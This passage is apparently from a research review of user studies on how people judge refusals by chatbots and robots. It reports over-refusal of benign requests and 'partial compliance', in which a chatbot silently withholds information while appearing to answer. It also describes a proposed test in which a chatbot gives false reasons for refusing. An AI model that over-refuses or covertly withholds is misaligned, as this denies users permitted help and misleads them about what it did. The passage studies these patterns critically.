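But a refusal can be both polite and clear. The Japanese example changes the apology, the pronouns and the honorifics without hiding the refusal. An explanation can come first, as in the Farsi replies, as long as the refusal follows. The email experiment also suggests this, since native speakers' ratings rose while directness stayed about the same.

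The right wording may also depend on how much harm a misunderstanding would do. *Itashikanemasu* is clear to most adults in Japan, but a learner who looks up its parts could read it as "I find it difficult" and expect the chatbot to try anyway. *O-shirabe dekimasen* is also humble in form, but its verb directly means "cannot." When a chatbot refuses to cancel someone's flight, the plainer verb is better, even if it is slightly less elegant.

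## Experiments on how users judge refusals by chatbots and robots

A refusal can be clear, grammatical and suited to the language and still annoy the person who receives it. To find out which wording people prefer, researchers ask them to rate different refusals. Robotics researchers started doing this before today's chatbots existed, because a robot that takes spoken orders will sooner or later get one it should refuse. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) describe two challenges, when to reject an order and how to reject it. In most of the experiments, researchers decide in advance when the machine will refuse and vary only how it does so.

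### Matching the reply to the request

*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) tested the idea that a refusal should threaten the requester's face in proportion to how wrong the request was. This seems to reverse Brown and Levinson's formula, in which a more serious face threat calls for more softening. The two ideas are compatible if people who ask for something seriously wrong are owed less tact.

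The 58 participants, all Americans recruited online, watched videos of a humanoid robot called Pepper teaching two students the game Battleship. One student leaves to take a phone call. The other then asks the robot either to give a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. The robot responds with either a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke ("You shouldn't ask me to look in her wallet. It's wrong!"). Everyone saw all four combinations of request and response, in varying order, and rated each on scales from 0 to 100. On the harshness scale, 50 meant just right.

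| Request | Reply | Harshness | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Question | About right | 1.4 |
| Hint | Rebuke | Too harsh | 88,850 |
| Wallet | Question | Not harsh enough | 2.7 |
| Wallet | Rebuke | About right | 3.0 |

A Bayes factor compares how likely the data are under two explanations. A factor of 1 favours neither, and a factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely under one as under the other. Only one of the four results in the table is well established: participants thought the rebuke far too harsh for someone who wanted a hint. The other three fit the hypothesis, but the evidence for them is weak.

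The rebuke for the hint was also the only reply that clearly made the robot less likeable. Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of the gentler reply, which is reasonable, since being too gentle about the wallet didn't measurably reduce the robot's likeability. But the likeability scores don't show that matching the reply to the request matters. The explanation that people simply like a robot less when it rebukes someone had a Bayes factor of 9.0 against no effect, close to the 10.3 of the best explanation. Adding an effect for the match between request and reply lowered the figure to 6.9.

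Both replies also criticise the student. The question is just a less direct way of saying the request is wrong, and neither reply is a neutral refusal like "I can't do that." A designer can therefore use the experiment to decide how harshly a robot should criticise, but not whether it should criticise at all.

The ratings give little support to the argument for criticism that it teaches people what is acceptable. Participants judged the wallet request much more serious than the hint, but the robot's reply did not affect how serious they thought either request was, or whether they thought it was permissible for the robot to comply. However, the participants were onlookers, and a rebuke might affect the person who receives it differently.

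### When a question implies consent

A robot's reply can affect moral judgements if it suggests that the robot might comply. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), Jackson and Williams give the example of a person ordering a robot to punch "the student" when two students are present. A typical dialogue system asks which student the person means before it checks whether punching anyone is acceptable. Because the answer matters only if the robot might do it, the question implies that the robot is willing to punch at least one of them. If the robot then refuses to punch the student named, it still hasn't ruled out punching the other.

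In earlier studies by the same researchers, people who had observed such an exchange believed more strongly that the robot would consider the act permissible, and came to see the act itself as more permissible. Jackson and Williams therefore had their robot simulate every possible meaning of an order before replying. If no meaning is acceptable, the robot explains why. If only one is, the robot says it assumes the speaker meant that one and acts on it. If several are, it asks the speaker to choose only among those. An experiment with participants indicated that this reduced both effects.

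The same risk applies to chatbots that ask questions before refusing. If a user openly asks for a blackmail letter and the chatbot asks how long it should be, the chatbot has implied that it will write one.

### The difficulty of calculating harshness

Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, wrote the idea of proportionate criticism as a formula, largely to show how much a simple formula leaves out. It adds the moral benefit of a reply to its social benefit, which is negative when the reply costs someone face. If only one person is listening, it comes to:

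U = (|Sₐ − Sᵢ| − |Sₐ − S꜀|) − I × F

U is the value of the reply. Sₐ is how serious the wrong really is, Sᵢ is how serious the listener thinks it is, and S꜀ is how serious the reply makes it sound. The part in brackets is therefore how much the reply could correct the listener's opinion. F is the face threat, and I is how much the listener minds losing face.

The next table uses invented numbers to apply the formula to Pepper's two requests. Seriousness runs from 0 to 10, and I is 1. The rebuke makes any request sound like an 8 and has a face threat of 4. The neutral refusal, "I can't do that", has a face threat of 1 and, by assumption, leaves the student's opinion unchanged.

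| Situation | Real seriousness | Student's opinion | Value of neutral refusal | Value of rebuke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet, student sees little wrong | 8 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Wallet, student knows it is wrong | 8 | 8 | −1 | −4 |
| Hint | 3 | 2 | −1 | −8 |

The rebuke is the better reply only in the first row, where the student can learn from it. If the student already knows that looking in the wallet is wrong, the rebuke makes them lose face without teaching them anything.

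Wen and Williams then explain what the formula leaves out. The people present may include the victim, who might welcome the robot's support or resent having a robot speak for them. Adding ten people to an audience of two probably increases the loss of face more than adding ten to an audience of 102, so the harm isn't a simple sum over the people present. Some loss of face may also be useful, because Confucian ethics treats a sense of shame as part of moral growth, and people may remember a harsh correction better. But Wen and Williams warn that a robot that gave this benefit too much weight might look for opportunities to shame people in public.

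A chatbot talking to one user avoids the problems that come from an audience. But it has more trouble judging how serious a request is, because it often can't tell what the user intends. It also often can't tell whether the user already knows the request is wrong.

### Refusing dangerous orders

Refusing can also make people trust a robot more. For *When Robots Say No* (2025), Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine, to read ten short scenes in which someone gives a robot a clearly risky order. In one, a supervisor tells it to carry a crate too heavy for it to lift safely. For each scene, participants saw one of three responses, chosen at random, and rated the robot from 1 to 7.

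| Response | Example | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The robot lifts the crate. | 2.84 |
| Empathic refusal | "I'm worried this is unsafe – it could harm me or others" | 6.11 |
| Constructive refusal | "I cannot lift this safely, but I can bring a dolly to move it" | 6.20 |

Participants judged the constructive refusals safest and the empathic ones most empathic, but trusted the robot almost equally after either. They trusted it much less when it complied, which is unsurprising because the order was dangerous. The study therefore shows that people trust a robot that refuses when it should, but provides little evidence about which kind of refusal earns more trust. No participant saw a plain refusal such as "I can't lift that", so the ratings can't show whether expressing empathy or offering an alternative adds anything.

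Kuzmenko and Shvai then built a simulation in which software agents learn when to refuse orders. They report that, in the simulation, explained refusals help sustain trust. But the simulation represents trust as a number, which a formula raises whenever an agent explains a refusal, so the result partly follows from how they built it and is not further evidence about people.

### Brief, factual, diverting and opinionated denials

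In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester and colleagues compared four ways of denying a chatbot user's request: a brief baseline denial that gave no reason, and factual, diverting and opinionated denials. They ran two studies, one on requests beyond the model's technical abilities and the other on requests that its policies restrict.

Participants found the brief denials significantly more frustrating than the other styles, and significantly less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, which steers the user towards something else. These results agree with the theory that a refuser should offer an alternative, and they suggest that users would dislike GPT-4o's usual refusal, which was one apologetic sentence with no reason. The brief denials also gave no reason, so the results don't show whether people disliked the brevity or the missing reason.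 A one-line refusal with a reason, such as "I can't open files", might do much better than "I can't help with that."

### Five replies to the same question

The most detailed experiment is by Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!* They recruited 480 people in the United States, who each rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Each participant used four simulated chatbots, one for each kind of risk: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, they saw two neutral questions on topics they had chosen, and had to imagine a benign motive for asking one and a malicious motive for asking the other. For example, someone asking how organisations prevent network intrusions might be an IT specialist protecting a company or a hacker trying to get past its defences.

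GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance:

- Direct refusal: the chatbot declines without elaborating.
- Explained refusal: it declines and gives a reason.
- Redirection: it declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance: it gives general information that nobody could act on, without saying that it is leaving anything out.
- Full compliance: it answers the question completely.

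Each participant saw each of the four kinds of refusal once and full compliance four times. (Zheng and colleagues count partial compliance as a refusal.) For half of the participants, the chatbots refused only the malicious requests, and for the other half, only the benign ones.

The next table shows how far each kind of refusal moved the average rating from the average for full compliance, on seven-point scales.

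| Rating | Direct refusal | Explained refusal | Redirection | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −3.68 | −3.08 | −2.79 | −1.42 |
| Satisfaction | −3.45 | −2.68 | −2.74 | −1.41 |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | −2.98 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −1.21 |
| Ethical appropriateness | −2.36 | −1.45 | −1.71 | −0.62 |
| Transparency | −2.63 | −1.10 | −1.77 | −0.94 |
| Frustration | +2.85 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +1.11 |

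Partial compliance did less than half as much damage as direct refusal on all of these measures. Explanations and redirection also reduced the damage, but by less. Redirection did not stand out as the diverting style had in Wester and colleagues' work. Participants found it slightly more helpful than an explained refusal but noticeably less transparent.

### Whether motives changed the ratings

Participants preferred full compliance even when their motives were malicious, which Zheng and colleagues find worrying. Their published figures do not support their claim that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with benign ones. Adding up the coefficients from their statistical model gives the following average satisfaction with each reply, on a scale from 1 to 7.

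| Reply | Benign motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

People who imagined a malicious motive were as satisfied with partial compliance as the others were, and more satisfied with the three open refusals. The conflict with the published claim comes from the study's design. A participant's motive and whether the chatbot refused together determine which half of the participants that person was in. A model that includes all three variables can't separate their effects, so its individual coefficients for malicious motives mean little. The sums of those coefficients are still meaningful and reproduce the overall differences in the previous table.

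The averages make sense, because someone who plans to break into a network should expect a chatbot to refuse, while an IT specialist has good reason to be annoyed. Expectations seemed to matter, since satisfaction was much more closely related to how well participants thought the reply matched expectations than to their motive. But participants gave both ratings on the same form, moments apart. Someone who disliked a reply may have marked it down on both, so the link doesn't prove that meeting expectations causes satisfaction.

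The questions also make full compliance look good. They included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" The researchers made sure that no reply contained harmful content, so full compliance with a malicious request meant giving a harmless answer to someone pretending to plan a misleading advertisement for a diet product. Most people would find it absurd to refuse to describe a balanced diet, whatever the asker's motive. The experiment is good evidence about over-refusals, but it can't show how people would judge a chatbot that gave a real attacker something dangerous.

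Role play adds to the uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues could not check whether participants kept to the motives they had been given. Even those who did had nothing at stake, since someone playing a blackmailer had no real use for the family history they asked for. Real users with an urgent question would probably find a refusal more frustrating, and real blackmailers would probably be more likely to try again.

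### Why partial compliance did well

Unlike the open refusals, partial compliance hid the refusal and gave users some information about their topic. In the samples that Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o as a guide, the redirection only offers to suggest general resources, whereas the partial answer contains a general statement about the subject. People may have liked partial compliance because they learned something from it, rather than because it hid the refusal.

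To separate these explanations, researchers would need a reply that gives the same information and openly states its limits. For the question about network intrusions, the two versions might look like this:

| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| Partial compliance | "Most organisations combine several layers of protection, depending on their size and the data they hold." |
| Open limit | "I'll keep this general and leave out specific tools. Most organisations combine several layers of protection, depending on their size and the data they hold." |

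Zheng and colleagues did not test an open version with the same information, so their results can't show whether people would rate it about as highly as a version that conceals something. If the ratings were similar, a developer could give users the general information without concealing anything. If people rated the open version much lower, the developer would face a conflict between pleasing users and being honest with them.

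Participants noticed that partial answers left something out, rating them 1.34 points less compliant than full ones. Direct refusals scored 4.18 points lower. Yet participants rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than an explained refusal when asked how transparent the chatbot seemed "in its decision-making about what to disclose". In an explained refusal, the chatbot says that it is withholding something and why, while in partial compliance, by definition, it says neither. The ratings therefore measure how open a reply seems, which can be quite different from how open it is.

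The advantage of partial compliance might also shrink over a longer conversation. Each participant saw one reply to each question and could not ask a follow-up. A real IT specialist who received the vague answer above would probably ask which layers of protection to use. After a second vague answer, they might realise that the chatbot had been avoiding the question. They might then feel betrayed, as the theory of social exclusion predicts people will when a friend sends them a mixed message. An experiment with single replies can't test this.

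Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that all their participants lived in the United States, and that opinions may vary with culture, age and knowledge of AI. Four fifths of the participants were native or bilingual speakers of English. Someone from a culture where a vague answer often means no might recognise partial compliance as a refusal sooner, and judge it differently.

### What reward models prefer

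Models rarely use partial compliance, even though users like it so much. When Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they found that partial compliance was less common than other kinds of refusal. The GPT-4 models relied most on direct refusals. One possible cause is the reward model, the program that scores a chatbot's answers during training.

Zheng and colleagues had five published reward models and GPT-4o score the five kinds of reply. They used their own neutral questions and 440 others that sounded harmful, each with no motive, a benign one or a malicious one. Partial compliance often ranked lowest among the refusals, and several of the models ranked direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to avoid partial compliance, the kind of refusal that participants liked best.

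The reward models disagreed. For requests that sounded harmful, two ranked full compliance first whatever the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. Most also changed their scores when they were given the motive. For the neutral questions, a malicious motive shifted their preference from full and partial compliance towards direct and explained refusals. The participants' ratings changed much less, perhaps because participants judged how a reply treated them, while the models' scores partly reflected what the user might do with it.

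A low score for partial compliance may be correct. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to make these replies vague, ambiguous or incomplete, so a reward model that gives higher scores to informative answers should score them low. Some reward schemes do encourage general answers, such as OpenAI's safe-completion training, which favours a safe overview over a bare refusal. Developers who want more general answers can change what they reward, though a scheme based only on users' ratings would favour full compliance even more.

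### Advice that feels like pressure

The advice that many models add to their refusals can provoke psychological reactance, the resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose. In Brown and Levinson's terms, such advice threatens negative face.

Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, studied reactance to chatbot advice, though not to refusals. Their 158 participants, all in the United States, imagined planning something against their own better judgement, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. When they told a chatbot about the plan, it tried to change their minds in one of three styles:

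- Direct: "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke."
- Polite: "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal"
- Verbal leakage, in which the chatbot seems to let its disapproval slip and then corrects itself, with hesitations such as "um" and "I mean".

Participants rated the messages on seven-point scales.

| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
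| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |

The polite style caused less anger than the direct one (effect size d = 0.70) and seemed less of a threat to freedom (d = 0.77). It was also the most persuasive, although some participants found it boring. Even the direct style made few people very angry, since its average anger rating of 2.45 is well below the middle of the scale. A chatbot that hesitated and pretended to let its disapproval slip annoyed people about as much as one that stated it directly.

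These participants could still eat the burger, whereas a refusal takes away the option the user wanted. A refusal might therefore cause more reactance, and polite wording might do less to reduce it. The results apply most directly to the advice inside a refusal. For example, "If you want to talk to your colleague, I can help you plan it" is just as clear as "You should talk to your colleague instead" and is likely to cause less resistance.

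Softening the refusal itself may not have the same effect. Cox and colleagues cite research by Mott and others in which people generally preferred direct and formal replies to indirect and informal ones when a robot didn't comply, for example after an inappropriate request. They also cite a study by Johnson and others in which words such as "can" and "could" made a refusal to a friend more polite but did not necessarily stop the friend from asking again. A developer could follow both findings by stating the refusal plainly and leaving the user free to take or ignore any advice.

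### Satisfaction and warranted trust

Zheng and colleagues hope their findings will help build systems that users trust, but they did not ask participants about trust. The closest things they measured were satisfaction, apparent transparency and willingness to use the chatbot again. People may keep using a chatbot because it is pleasant or free, without believing what it tells them. They may also trust a chatbot even when it refuses their requests.

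Some studies of other AI behaviour measure users' trust and satisfaction separately. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), which examines how users evaluate sycophantic AI (systems that tell people what they want to hear), used one statement to ask participants whether they trusted the information and reasoning, and another to ask whether they were satisfied with the conversation. An experiment on refusals could easily do the same.

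Even a direct question about trust measures only how much people trust a system, not whether its behavior warrants that trust. Kuzmenko and Shvai's participants had good grounds for their answers because they could see that one robot had obeyed a dangerous order and another had refused it. Chatbot users usually see less of what a system does, and tone alone can influence their trust. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Metzger and others in which people trusted chatbots more when the chatbots communicated with greater authority. A confident refusal might therefore seem trustworthy even when the reason it gives is wrong.

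Suppose two small-business owners ask a chatbot how to protect their networks. The first receives partial compliance, mistakes it for a complete answer and follows it. The second receives an open refusal, is irritated and hires a specialist. The first would probably give higher ratings on Zheng and colleagues' questionnaire, because they wouldn't know what the chatbot had left out, but the second would have the safer network.

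An experiment could detect this by asking people after each reply whether they thought it was complete, then letting them look elsewhere. People whose trust was warranted would search further after a partial answer and stop after a full one. Researchers could also have the chatbot give a false reason for some refusals, such as claiming to be unable to answer, and later let participants see it answer the same question for someone else. A polite excuse like this might raise the first set of ratings and lower the second.

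## How users of deployed chatbots respond to refusals

In most rating experiments, people judge refusals of requests that a researcher chose. Users of deployed chatbots make their own requests, and can respond to a refusal by arguing, rewording the request or leaving the chat. Researchers have studied these users through interviews, chat logs and votes on competing answers.

Refusals are a small share of the responses chatbot users see. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sampled responses from two public collections of chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where people try out models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations. About 2.5 per cent of the sampled responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M were refusals, and fewer than 1 per cent in WildChat. Refusals were no more common before a complaint than elsewhere, so most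 complaints were about poor answers. Refusals could still be harmful, because these figures miss the reactions of users who leave without commenting.

### Votes on pairs of answers

On the website Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), visitors see two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and judge which is better. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single prompt.

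To find the refusals among almost 100,000 answers automatically, Pasch first labelled 3,500 answers by hand. These came from comparisons in which at least one answer contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The labels separated normal answers from refusals and disclaimers, and ethical reasons from technical ones. A disclaimer mentions a limit but still attempts the task, as when a model says it can't be sure of a football team's line-up and then suggests one. Pasch then used the labels to train RoBERTa, an older language model that is good at sorting text. It correctly labelled 88 per cent of the answers held back from training.

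The next table gives the results as percentages. The last column covers only comparisons with a normal answer.

| Answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.2 | 36 | 33 | 31 | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2 | 38 | 34 | 28 | 27 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7 | 30 | 39 | 31 | 25 |
| Technical refusal | 3.2 | 16 | 46 | 39 | 13 |
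| Ethical refusal | 2.7 | 8 | 51 | 41 | 4 |

Voters disliked both kinds of refusal, but they disliked ethical refusals more. The difference remained after Pasch controlled for which models were competing and how long their answers were. Disclaimers did much better than refusals, presumably because the user still got an attempt at an answer.

An "ethical refusal" in this study doesn't have to contain moral language. Pasch's example is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking a computer. Li and colleagues would code it as a bare refusal, because the reader has to infer the ethical reason from the prompt. The 8 per cent figure therefore combines curt refusals with lectures, and can't show which kind voters disliked more.

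### Length, fit and sensitive topics

Pasch also found that, among ethical refusals, an increase in length of one standard deviation (a measure of how much lengths typically vary) went with a win rate about 9 percentage points higher. Pasch suggests that users appreciate the effort of an explanation or an alternative. But the same increase went with a gain of about 8 points across all answers, so longer refusals may do better because Arena voters like longer answers in general. Among technical refusals, length made no clear difference.

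Pasch measured how well each refusal fitted its prompt with a program that turns texts into lists of numbers representing their meaning and compares the lists. "I can't look up today's gold price" would score higher than "I can't help with that" in reply to a question about gold. A one-standard-deviation improvement in fit was associated with a gain of 1.6 points for ethical refusals and 2.5 points for technical ones, compared with 0.6 points for answers in general. These gains are small, but unlike the effect of length, they seem to be larger for refusals than for other answers. Mentioning the topic may reassure users that the model understood them.

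Pasch ran the prompts that had led to ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags content such as violence, hate and illegal activity. The tool flagged only 30 per cent of them. The rest often involved jokes, cheating in video games and other minor matters. Refusals won 11 per cent of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7 per cent when it had not. Pasch concludes that users are more willing to accept a refusal when the request is clearly inappropriate.

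Another possible explanation is that the rival model is also more likely to refuse a clearly inappropriate prompt, and a refusal has a better chance against another refusal than against a full answer. Ties were also more common for flagged prompts (45 per cent, against 38), as we would expect if both models often refused. This comparison did not account for the rival's answer, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

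### What votes leave out

A vote shows which answer a user preferred, which may not be the answer the model should have given. If one model refuses to write a threatening message to a user's former partner and another writes it, the user will presumably vote for the one that wrote it. Similarly, Liu and colleagues noticed in chat logs that users tended to praise models for going along with inappropriate requests. Training a model only on votes and praise could therefore discourage the refusals that matter most.

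The votes also can't show that people resent ethical reasons more than technical ones, because the two kinds of refusal respond to different prompts. Suppose a user asks for today's gold price and one model replies that it has no live data. The other model may have none either, so any price it gives could be wrong, and a careful voter might prefer the refusal. But if a user asks for a tasteless joke, a model that doesn't refuse can usually write one. Ethical refusals may lose more often because users miss out on more when a model refuses. To test the effect of the reason, researchers would have to refuse the same prompt for different reasons and compare each refusal with the same rival answer.

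Arena voters may also differ from ordinary users. *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model* (Okada, 2024) compared 58 chats between non-experts and GPT-3.5 with 58 chats from the Arena. In 22 per cent of the non-experts' chats, the user asked what the chatbot could do before making a request, as in "Do you know anything about knitting?" Conversation analysts call this a pre-request, and it lets the other party mention a problem early so that nobody has to refuse. None of the Arena chats contained one. People who visit a website to test models have little reason to try to avoid a refusal, which barely inconveniences them because a second answer is already on the screen.

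### Taking a request to another model

Arena users see answers from two language models, but elsewhere a user who wants a second answer has to look for it. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Arena data to estimate how refusals affect users' choices. They built a discrete choice model, which is a statistical tool for inferring what people value from what they choose. It covers both whether users write a safe or a risky prompt and which language model's answer they prefer, given that either may refuse.

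One study found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares than open-source models, but refused more often. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. If a government required every model to follow the same moderation rules, open-source models would lose that advantage, and the market could become more concentrated among proprietary companies.

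This projection is based on votes, not on records of people switching chatbots. Arena visitors don't know which models they are comparing until they have voted, so they can't take a risky prompt to a model they know to be lenient. The projection still raises a problem for anyone who measures safety by counting one model's refusals, because a refusal may stop a harmful request or the user may just take it to another chatbot.

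### Refusals during mental health support

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, all in the United States. Thirteen of the users had received refusals while seeking support. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals for 40 to 60 minutes each and looked for common themes.

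In the survey, participants read about refusals taken from news reports and Reddit and rated their psychological impact from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64, both close to the neutral midpoint. Participants expected the effects to be worse in the short term (3.49) than in the long term (4.07). Most of the examples came from people describing bad experiences, so these ratings don't suggest that refusals in this setting are generally very harmful. The survey didn't measure long-term effects, so participants had to guess them.

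The interviews show individual reactions that an average can hide. One man told a chatbot that a single drink now tired him more than several had when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this infantilising and began to wonder what the system would do with what he had told it. He had hardly requested anything, so this was an over-refusal, and it also made him feel less safe.

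Interviewees distinguished between hard refusals, such as "I can't help with that", and soft ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. One woman said hard refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she had come to prefer them because "they're easy to identify". She said soft refusals might seem gentler to a newcomer, but regular users learn to recognise the stock phrases and find it harder to tell what is going on. Her account suggests the high ratings for partial compliance in experiments with single replies might not last. But this is one person's experience, and nobody has followed users for long enough to check.

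After a refusal, the interviewees did different things:

- One man was angry at first but later decided that the chatbot had been right to tell him to seek help. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre.
- Another user accepted that the machine was trying to be safe, but "still felt like nobody could help me".
- A woman whom ChatGPT had refused turned to Google's Gemini, which gave her some guidance, though not as much as she wanted.

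A test that scored only the refusal would give all three cases the same result, so Tang and colleagues propose judging a refusal as part of a longer experience that starts with the user's expectations of the chatbot and continues after the refusal. They argue that developers should decide what effect a refusal should have on the user and plan the turns that follow. The professionals pointed out that therapists sometimes have to break a client's trust, for example by calling for emergency help, but can then work to repair the relationship. Chatbots usually have no equivalent way to repair it.

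Some of the participants' suggestions are simple, such as having a chatbot explain its limits before someone confides in it, or ask which of two crisis services the person would rather use. Others carry risks. One professional suggested that a chatbot could check whether a user had contacted the services it recommended, because people don't like to disappoint someone they have a relationship with. This might work, but it would use the user's attachment to the chatbot as leverage, and other professionals in the study were already worried about that attachment.

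Following up also requires knowing why someone hasn't taken the advice. One interviewee avoided crisis lines because she feared they would trace her location or send the police. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) suggests that chatbots rarely find out about such obstacles. It examined conversations in which users repeatedly turned down suggestions to get outside help for suicidal thoughts. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2 per cent asked what was stopping the person. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help after almost every one of ten refusals. The study didn't measure how the replies affected users, but asking about an obstacle seems better than repeating advice the user has just rejected.

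The interviews can't show how common any of these reactions are. Participants volunteered, so people with strong feelings about the subject may be overrepresented, and only six participants were users. The interviews do provide a list of reactions that larger studies could count.

### Can an abrupt refusal cause harm?

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) defines "abrupt refusal secondary harm" as the psychological harm caused when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly end an emotional conversation. The harm is "secondary" because it comes from the protective measure rather than the original problem. Ni and Yang compare such a refusal to a therapist ending treatment without warning, which professional ethics forbids because the client may feel abandoned.

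In place of an abrupt refusal, they propose a gradual one, which they call the Compassionate Completion Standard. In outline, the chatbot would:

1. Explain early in the conversation that safety rules limit some topics.
2. Acknowledge the person's distress when a risk appears, before mentioning any rule.
3. Explain the limit in plain language and say that it comes from the system's design, not from anything the user did.
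4. Offer at least two safe options, such as a calming exercise or help with planning a call to a helpline.
5. Agree on a next step, check that it suits the person and explain how they can resume the conversation later.

Ni and Yang present all this as a concept and a design to be tested, and their paper discloses that one of them founded a company that explores the use of AI in education and mental health. Their main example is an anonymous social media post by someone who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted. Some of Tang and colleagues' interviewees described similar feelings, including a man who felt he was losing a friend. These accounts make the idea plausible, but they don't show how much of the distress came from the wording.

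These refusals tend to occur when someone is already in distress, so if the person feels worse an hour later, the cause could be the abrupt wording, the loss of the conversation or the crisis that triggered the refusal. Ni and Yang accept that researchers must separate the effect of the wording from the person's existing vulnerability. They call for long-term studies of how often the harm occurs and how severe it is, and for randomised trials of the gradual approach.

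A trial could give everyone the same crisis information and vary only whether the refusal is abrupt or gradual. Researchers could then compare the two groups' distress and how many people in each contacted a helpline or a friend. Ni and Yang also want trials to check whether the gentler approach prolongs dangerous conversations. That is a serious possibility, because a chatbot that keeps offering to talk may give a person in crisis less reason to call anyone else. Regular users might also come to see the five steps as another set of stock phrases.

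### What chat logs record

Researchers can study how larger numbers of people respond to refusals by looking at what users type next. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, did this with conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, covering 15 models released up to 2025. The study mainly asked whether a refusal makes people less likely to send another message.

People who write risky prompts tend to send fewer messages whatever the reply, so a simple comparison of refused and answered prompts would be misleading. With Koala, an older model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to about 3 points when Kireyev controlled for differences between the prompts.

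Kireyev's solution depends on the randomness in how models write. The same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. One request for an invented episode of *Encanto* appeared word for word in ten conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo refused it nine times and answered it once. Chance decided which users got the answer, almost as in an experiment. Kireyev used such cases, along with statistical adjustments for the content and riskiness of other prompts, to estimate:

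τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

T = 1 means that the model refused. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is the same for an answer. E is the average, so τ is how much refusals changed the chance of another message among users who received a refusal. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, Kireyev's figures imply that 14.1 per cent of these users wrote again and that 27.5 per cent would have done so after an answer, so τ is −13.4 percentage points.

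Thirteen samples, each combining one model with one set of conversations, were large enough for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points, and in the other six it had no clear effect. For the same version of GPT-4o, the reduction was 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic and 2.9 in a sample selected for risky prompts, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model. The method would fail if something Kireyev didn't measure affected both whether the model refused and whether the user sent another message.

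Kireyev also had GPT-5.4 mini sort the messages that users sent after a refusal. The published percentages cover only users who replied, which makes persistence look more common than it was. The second column of this table uses Kireyev's counts to include all of the roughly 22,200 conversations in which the model refused the user's first request.

| What the user did next | Share of all refused conversations | Share of those who wrote something |
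|---|---|---|
| Sent nothing more | 86% | |
| Sent a blank message | 2% | |
| Repeated or reworded the request | 7% | 58% |
| Escalated, for example with threats or manipulation | 2% | 20% |
| Changed the subject | 1% | 10% |
| Complained without trying again | 1% | 8% |
| Other, including thanks and small talk | 1% | 4% |

Most users left the conversation after a refusal, and many would have left after an answer too. Among those who replied, escalation was about three times as common after a refusal as after an answer, and complaints were about eight times as common. Some of this difference may come from the requests themselves, because Kireyev didn't match the two groups prompt by prompt for this comparison.

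A user who leaves a conversation may still pursue the request in a new chat or with another company's model. Kireyev notes that users often submitted nearly identical prompts more than once. In the largest sample, 93 per cent of conversations came from an internet address that appeared more than once. The 7 per cent who reworded a request in the same chat are therefore a minimum estimate of those who tried again.

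In one of Okada's transcripts, a user asked for restaurants within a mile, and the chatbot replied that it had no real-time data. The user asked what counted as real-time data, then why the chatbot couldn't send historical data instead, and finally what it knew most about. The chatbot defined the term but answered the other two questions with general statements about being a language model, and the user left. The user treated the stated reason as an obstacle to get past, as people do with each other. If the chatbot had offered to list well-known restaurants in a city the user named, the argument might have ended after one turn.

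### Clarification and attempts to obtain harmful help

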